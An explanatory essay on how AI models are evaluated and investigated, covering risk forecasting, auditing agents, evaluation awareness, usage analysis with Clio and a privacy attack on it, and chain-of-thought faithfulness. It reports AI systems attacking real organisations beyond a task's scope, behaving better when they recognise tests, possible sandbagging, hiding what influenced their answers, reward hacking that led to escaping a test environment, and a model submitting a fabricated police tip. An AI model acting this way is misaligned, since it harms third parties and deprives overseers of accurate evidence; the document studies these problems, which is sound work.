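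Testers sometimes leave out safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and with real internet access, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

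That is 21% of the runs. The test is much better evidence of what the model might do if the safeguards failed than of the risk to someone using an ordinary Claude product, which has the safeguards and rarely gets a hacking task. It also shows that a "simulated" test can have real victims if it has a real internet connection.

Safety training can change a score too, because a low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of ability. Anthropic attributes a lower score for Claude Opus 4.1 on one task about acquiring and designing viruses to not having used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. In its tests of dangerous biological knowledge, Anthropic therefore generally reports the highest score that any version achieved. This is sensible for estimating the worst case, but the published score may come from a version that no customer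 can use.

### Predicting success on a particular question

Zhou and colleagues also wanted to predict whether a given model would get a given question right, and to explain the prediction.

The researchers began with written scales for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to work out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on these scales, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

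They then ran 15 models on all the questions and estimated each model's abilities on the same scales. To measure knowledge of natural science at level 4, for instance, they used only questions that rate 4 on that scale and no higher on any other, so that a failure probably has something to do with natural science. The curve they fitted to the success rates has roughly this form:

chance of success at demand level d = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − θ)))

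Here k determines how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and θ is the model's ability, the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would answer about 79% of level-3 questions and 33% of level-5 questions correctly. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower its average score but barely change the ability estimate.

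Such a profile can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and higher abilities on the other scales wouldn't help. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, numbers and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

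To make the predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each AI model, using the 18 ratings for a question and the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing. They compared these models with two predictors that work from the text of the question, a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose and a predictor that uses numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on material held out of training, averaged over the 15 AI models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

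| Held out of training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The last row matters most for users because their next request may not resemble any benchmark. The demand ratings keep much of their predictive value there, with a small calibration error of 0.04. The other two methods had apparently learned details of particular benchmarks.

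In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen a model's answer and its default explanation reached an AUC of about 0.6, which is lower than the demand ratings achieve before the model has answered. The comparison is rough because the models were different and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models had low confidence.

The method loses more accuracy on reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell from 0.88 on individual questions to 0.83 on whole benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of varied and very difficult questions, which could be fixed. They may be right, but models have improved a great deal since o1, so the set would need many harder questions before it could help with current systems.

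The explanations are also less well supported than the predictions. A predictor that used only six of the scales did about as well as one that used the full set, so good predictions don't confirm that a model has 18 separate abilities. This hardly matters to a user, because a warning that a request is probably beyond the system would be useful even if the list of abilities is wrong, though someone would have to build that warning into the product.

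### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Ability profiles describe ordinary mistakes, which turn up in any large test. A serious failure might happen only once in a hundred thousand uses, so a system could pass a large test and still fail this way once deployed.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and evaluators run n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

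(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 tests with no failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. To lower the upper limit to one failure in ten million uses, the evaluators would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

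The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 tests are variations on three stories, they are closer to three independent tests than to 3,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a small sample. A single response either contains a harmful instruction or doesn't, but asking each phrasing of a question thousands of times might show that one produces the harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 1,000. They call this rate the elicitation probability. It differs between phrasings even when no harmful response has yet appeared, and the highest values follow a pattern that the researchers can extrapolate to forecast rare behaviours.

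The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For each query, the researchers convert the elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

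For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in a thousand has 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75 again. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. Someone who sent the riskiest query in 100,000 50 times would get the harmful response about once on average, although the original test might never have produced that response.

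Small risks also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, presumably where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

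Accuracy to within a factor of ten is often enough to decide whether a release needs another safeguard. The harder problem is that most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers searched whole responses for a keyword that would signal useful instructions. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

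They also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that give a model a job and a personality, then used multiple-choice questions to see whether any would lead it to seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any set of instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when the small sample contained no set of instructions that made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's choice between two given options may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

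None of the forecasts went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the large query sets came from the same source as the small ones. Real users find new uses for a system, and attackers try another approach when one fails. The method addresses the size of a test, but its results still depend on the test resembling real use.

### Models as experimental subjects

Jackson and colleagues use an approach from economics in which a researcher infers a goal from choices and uses it to predict further choices. The approach is attractive because a person who knew what a model was trying to achieve could predict its behaviour even in a new situation.

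Suppose a model divides money between itself and a stranger, and that it acts as if it values each outcome at

value = own money + w · stranger's money

where w is the weight it gives to the stranger. Offered $60 for itself, or $50 with $20 for the stranger, it takes the second option. That means 50 + 20w is more than 60, so w is above 0.5. Offered $60 for itself, or $50 with $15 for the stranger, it takes the $60, so w is below about 0.67. These two choices predict a third. Offered $100 for itself, or $60 with $50 for the stranger, the model should take the $100, because the alternative is worth at most about $93 to it.

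The third choice is held out to test the prediction, which can fail. If the model behaves generously when the question mentions a charity and selfishly when it mentions a business deal, no single value of w describes its choices. Jackson and colleagues propose measuring this dependence on context, since people want a system to adapt in some respects and stay constant in others. Their article sets out a research programme rather than testing one method, so it supports no general figure for the accuracy of such predictions. They also suggest questionnaires about personality and values, but the answers must likewise be checked against the model's behaviour, because a model that describes itself as cautious might still delete a user's files.

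Researchers also use AI models, called auditing agents, to examine other models in a less controlled way. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. The auditing agent then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, and tries to bring out the behaviour in question over many turns. Another model reads the transcripts and scores them for traits such as deception. Researchers can thus explore far more situations than people could write by hand.

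An audit like this finds examples, but it doesn't produce a forecast whose accuracy anyone could check on held-out data. If an auditing agent gets a model to deceive someone in 5 of 100 conversations, the 5% depends on how hard the agent pushed and which situations the researcher chose. Differences between models are no easier to interpret. In its account of audits from July 2026, Anthropic notes that one model may appear to fail less often than another partly because the auditors didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made it fail. Before drawing conclusions about real use, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

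### When a model recognises the test

The second of those questions has become harder to answer because models increasingly detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

The problem became more widely known in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of deception in the model but could not rule out that this was partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025). Reading the transcripts can't settle the question, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and one that writes "this looks like a test" and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway.

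Anthropic therefore intervened inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the experiment. Certain features (patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name) had grown stronger during training. Researchers labelled one "fake or suspicious content" and another "rationalism and AI safety". The same features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail. The researchers then suppressed these features by steering (changing the activations while the model runs). The model stated much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

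This experiment is better evidence than a transcript because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the effect. It suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. The size of the increase is harder to apply to real use. Suppressing a feature can disturb a model in other ways, so the increase is convincing only if suppressing unrelated features doesn't have the same effect. A feature such as "fake or suspicious content" probably also helps the model outside tests, for instance when it reads a fraudulent email, so suppressing it may make the model behave differently from how it would with a real user.

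Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the tests were many similar versions of three extreme scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that in the other cases it recognised the test without saying so. The company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of this kind.

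Later models recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released later that year, Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts of automated audits using readings from inside the model. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found awareness of the test had shaped an actual choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

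Cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness of being tested affected a choice, but not whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This seems fair, because a model that recognises a test might act more carefully, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also take a risk because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

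The size of the effect matters more than the 43%, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 3,000 audits find no failures, and awareness shaped the behaviour in 43% of them. If those audits provide no evidence about real use, 1,710 remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%, which is tolerable. But awareness is probably most common in the strangest and most extreme scenarios, as it was with Claude Haiku 4.5. The remaining audits would then be mostly mild ones, in which little could have gone wrong, and would provide almost no useful evidence about extreme situations.

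Making tests more realistic should help, though a more capable model may notice smaller flaws. Developers can also train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic includes this expectation in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. But evaluators would still have to check that the training had worked, which requires either a test the model doesn't recognise or a way to examine the model's internal workings.

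### What an outside reviewer made of the evidence

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has solved these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developer intended) that it doesn't know about. The report bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its assessment of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only the weaker conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

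Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one if they can't all fail for the same reason, but these arguments might. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the current models' test results and the earlier models' good record are less reassuring. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July, but their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling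 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Evidence about capabilities is easier to trust than evidence about aims, because a model can't pass a difficult test by accident, but it may behave well only while it is being tested. Evidence that a model's capabilities are limited is only temporarily reassuring, though, since each new model is likely to be more capable. This evidence also depends on behavioural tests, so a model that deliberately did badly would appear less capable than it was. The *Risk Report* also lists this among its limitations.

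Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the closer access that Anthropic later gave to some METR staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could not have reached the same conclusion.

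## What records of real use show, and who can see them

Developers hold records of real use as well as test results. Their staff can't simply read the records of use, because people send chatbots millions of messages a day and tell them about their illnesses and their employers' plans. Developers have therefore built tools that summarise conversations automatically, and they also study individual records in detail when a system does something seriously wrong. Outsiders mostly learn what developers decide to publish.

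### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio. Its developers, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), compare it to Google Trends. Suppose a user asks Claude to help write a complaint to a landlord about a damp flat. Clio processes the conversation as follows.

1. An AI model notes a few attributes of the conversation, such as its language and the task. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information, so the note might be "draft a complaint to a landlord", with no name or address.
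2. Another model turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the notes into groups. It looks for group centres that make the total squared distance between the notes and their centres as small as possible.
3. Clio discards every group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
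4. A model reads a sample of notes from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because the test conversations were written to fit a category and people often change the subject.

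The researchers also followed 5,000 real conversations through the steps and found no private information in the final summaries. Each summary covers many conversations, so the test is smaller than it seems. If every group had at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 summaries, and finding no leaks in 100 summaries is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 3%.

Testing for accidental leaks also reveals little about deliberate attacks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that were likely to be grouped with that person's and influence the summary. The attack revealed the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results. A minimum group size offers little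 protection when the attacker has written most of the conversations in the group.

The attack worked less often as the total number of conversations grew, and nobody has shown that it works on the live service. Outside testers whom Anthropic hired in 2026 could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. They add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions.

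They recommend a formal guarantee, which some other systems offer. The usual one is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result. For every possible set of summaries S,

P(S with your conversation) ≤ e^ε · P(S without it)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including your conversation makes any particular result at most about 11% more likely, no matter what data an attacker plants. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees hard to apply to summaries written in ordinary language.

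### What usage studies found

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million Claude.ai conversations, at over 10%. Some uses would have been hard to guess, such as having Claude run tabletop role-playing games. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which also relied on automated classification, found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming and that roughly 70% were unrelated to work. The categories aren't the same, but the results differ enough to suggest that records from one product are a poor guide to how people use another.

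Clio also revealed faults in Anthropic's safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues compared the filters' flags with a model's separate ratings of how worrying the conversations were. The filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless requests for help with a CV, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Developers can use these findings to fix the filters, but a user whose CV triggers one sees only that something went wrong.

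These records show much more clearly what people ask for than whether the answers helped them. Someone who copies a wrong figure into a tax return leaves the same kind of record as someone who copies a correct one. Clio also can't find rare events, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and discards small groups.

Anthropic's statement to users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations applies only to the aggregate studies. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it keeps small groups of conversations in the results, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to accounts, and a few authorised employees may read flagged conversations. One such investigation exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

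Later studies have looked more closely at how people work with agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One aim was to learn whether people without programming experience can direct the agent through complex work.

Outsiders can't check such results. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." A pilot that spring partly addressed this. Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies and run them through Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, and it released the aggregate data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The outside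 teams chose the questions, so they could learn things that Anthropic hadn't thought to ask about. But Anthropic supplied the sample, excluded business customers and reviewed every group before sharing it, so the teams could not independently verify that the summaries matched the conversations.

Open collections make that kind of checking possible. WildChat, the source of the impossible requests that O'Brien and colleagues studied, and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain the conversations themselves, so anyone can read them, dispute a classification or send the same requests to a newer model. However, the conversations come from people who used free research websites and may not be typical. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test the models' limits in LMSYS. More representative records exist, but researchers currently can't read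 them.

### Finding out why a model did something

Investigators explaining a one-time event start with its transcript, which records the model's reasoning text, its actions and the replies it received. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they took harmful actions against real organisations.

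Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. While preparing material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated search flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found only the four known incidents at that level of severity, which is fairly good evidence that the other transcripts contained nothing as severe.

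In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic based this on their reasoning text, in which Claude Mythos 5 in particular repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In September, the company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

It changed its view after experiments in which investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each reply from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly said they were real after about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question, while the model in the original run could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But after the other 72% of its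 actions, it described its surroundings as simulated, so the context of the task seems to have changed how it interpreted the same evidence.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could do real harm. It answered yes 13% of the time, and 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When the investigators followed a yes by asking why it was continuing, it retracted the yes in 56% of cases. These answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, and the investigators had no way to tell which ones were honest.

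Reruns with changed inputs avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Investigators change one detail in the transcript, let the model continue from that point many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. If the change makes no difference, the model's choice probably didn't depend on that detail. The table compares Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

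| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Still acted in about 45% of reruns, as without the change |
| Mythos 5 | Added an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the limits of the task just before it acted | Stopped in 90% |
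| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Still accessed its systems in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Accessed them in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an explicit ban from the operator | Never accessed them |

The two models did similar harm for apparently different reasons. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to act, so a notice about permission made a difference and more proof that the company was real did not. Added signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. They raised the share of reruns in which it mentioned, at the decisive point, that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The effect of the reminder also faded within a few turns,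 which suggests that the model kept going partly because it had already started. A developer could act on either finding, for instance by having a monitor repeat the limits of a task throughout a long run.

These percentages are less certain than the comparisons between them. Other AI models invented some of the replies and graded the results, and each rerun began with a transcript in which the model had already gone some way towards causing harm. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak signs that its stated certainty didn't match its internal state, but considered them inconclusive.

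### What the investigation left open

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company could not establish whether the model knew that its targets were real, or what in its training had caused the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, had suggested that flaws in some reinforcement learning tasks were a cause, because they let a model earn the reward by cheating. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not go as far in the same simulations.

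This experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. The September assessment found examples of biased reasoning in training records. If the tasks had directly rewarded it, the examples would probably have become more common as training went on, but they did not. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, so a developer may be able to reduce a fault without knowing its cause.

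It is also unclear how much safer the newer models are. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do if they wrongly said that a real system was simulated.

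A model's instructions can sometimes explain part of what it did. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious events, which the company said had minimal effect on the world. In one, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it found a police form about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an imaginary witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. This doesn't explain why the model made up a witness.

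The Philadelphia police said that they received the tip on July 18 but that it was flagged as spam, so nobody investigated it. Only Anthropic had the transcript that explained the tip, and the police called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report the event "unacceptable".

The UK AI Security Institute ran the British test described earlier and had its own records, so it could disclose the incident in August and publish an independent report in October, alongside Anthropic's. METR has signed an agreement to conduct its own investigation of the four September incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

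### Who gets to see the results

The public usually learns about a model's tests and known problems from its system card, a long document the developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with some passages removed. In an earlier report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its technical employees could read the removed text. It said it would also share the text with some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

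How much AI companies disclose varies widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 for publishing specific facts about their models and practices. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean every company became more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The index measures only whether companies disclose information, not whether users can understand it.

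Some evidence can't be public because it would help attackers or competitors. Companies instead show it to outsiders, who report their conclusions. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but newer arrangements give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but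 OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it reported that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, about which METR itself was quite uncertain.

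Not everyone agrees that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (as METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last point seems the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't send its supervisor away. Still, METR has criticised Anthropic publicly, and even an evaluator that can't stop a release can tell the public things it would not otherwise know.

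Laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It covers developers that make large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

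These duties leave out much of what a user would want to know. California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The false police tip clearly falls outside it, and the four cybersecurity incidents probably do too, based on the published facts, so the public knows of them largely because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Incident reports go to a state office, which is to publish only anonymised summaries. Neither law requires a developer to publish how often its chatbot gives wrong answers about medicine or voting.

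No published study seems to have tested whether ordinary users read or understand system cards. The closest evidence concerns privacy policies and terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Even fewer users probably read system cards, because nobody has to open one to use a chatbot, whereas the students had to accept the terms to join. Journalists and specialists do read system cards, and most people who know about a finding such as the police tip will have learned of it from the news.

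## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

Few users read system cards, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and many products show some reasoning by default. The model's own words are therefore the explanation most people see.

A model's account of its reasoning may be a chain of thought, a summary of one, or an explanation written after the answer. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers and uses the text so far as input as it continues, so the chain of thought is part of the computation. Many products instead show a summary that a model writes from the chain of thought. If the user later asks "why did you say that?", the model generates new text that fits the conversation so far, which in some products no longer includes the original chain of thought.

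Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and adds that her sister, a pharmacist, thinks it's fine. The chatbot says yes, which may be wrong because ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs. Its chain of thought discusses doses, the summary reads "Checked for interactions", and when she asks why, the chatbot writes that short-term use is usually safe. If it would have said no without the remark about the sister, all three accounts are unfaithful, even if they sound sensible, because they leave out what decided the answer.

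OpenAI has shown users summaries of its models' chains of thought since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. The exact text is valuable to competitors, who can train their own models on it, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also treats protecting that text as a matter of cyber safety. Outsiders who can't see the original can't measure what a summary leaves out. Most of the research concerns the chain of thought itself, which developers can read and most users can't.

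### The planted-hint test

Researchers have no list of a model's real reasons to compare with its chain of thought, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from another answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

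Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one variant, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

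Those models were not trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, like the professor's opinion, while others offered an answer that the model should not have used, for instance one that came from unauthorised access to a system. The main measure is

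disclosure rate = D / S

S is the number of questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, and D is the number of those questions on which its reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so a few of the switches in S have nothing to do with the hint. The researchers corrected for this by looking at how often the model switched between two answers that the hint did not favour. If p is the rate of switches to the hinted answer, q is the rate of switches to some other answer, and each question has n options, then

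corrected rate = (D / S) / α, where α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)

For example, suppose that on four-option questions a model switches to the hinted answer 20% of the time and to one of the two remaining answers 4% of the time, or 2% for each. Chance accounts for about 2 of the 20 points, so α is 0.9. If the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the switches, dividing by α gives a corrected rate of about 28%.

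On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints that the models should not have used, the rates were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, at about 2,100 tokens (pieces of words) compared with 1,400 when it mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training did not penalize the model for mentioning the hint.

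These rates apply only where a hint changed the answer, and the researchers chose hints that a model can follow in a single step, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. They do show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the sister is poor evidence that she made no difference.

Later tests cover more models but mostly measure something slightly different. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations of how well a second AI model, the monitor, can work out what a model did by reading its reasoning. Some of them change the input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer, much like the hint test. Others check whether it can tell which method the model used, or whether the result has a particular fault. The monitor doesn't need an open admission if it can infer the answer from other clues.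 The score is

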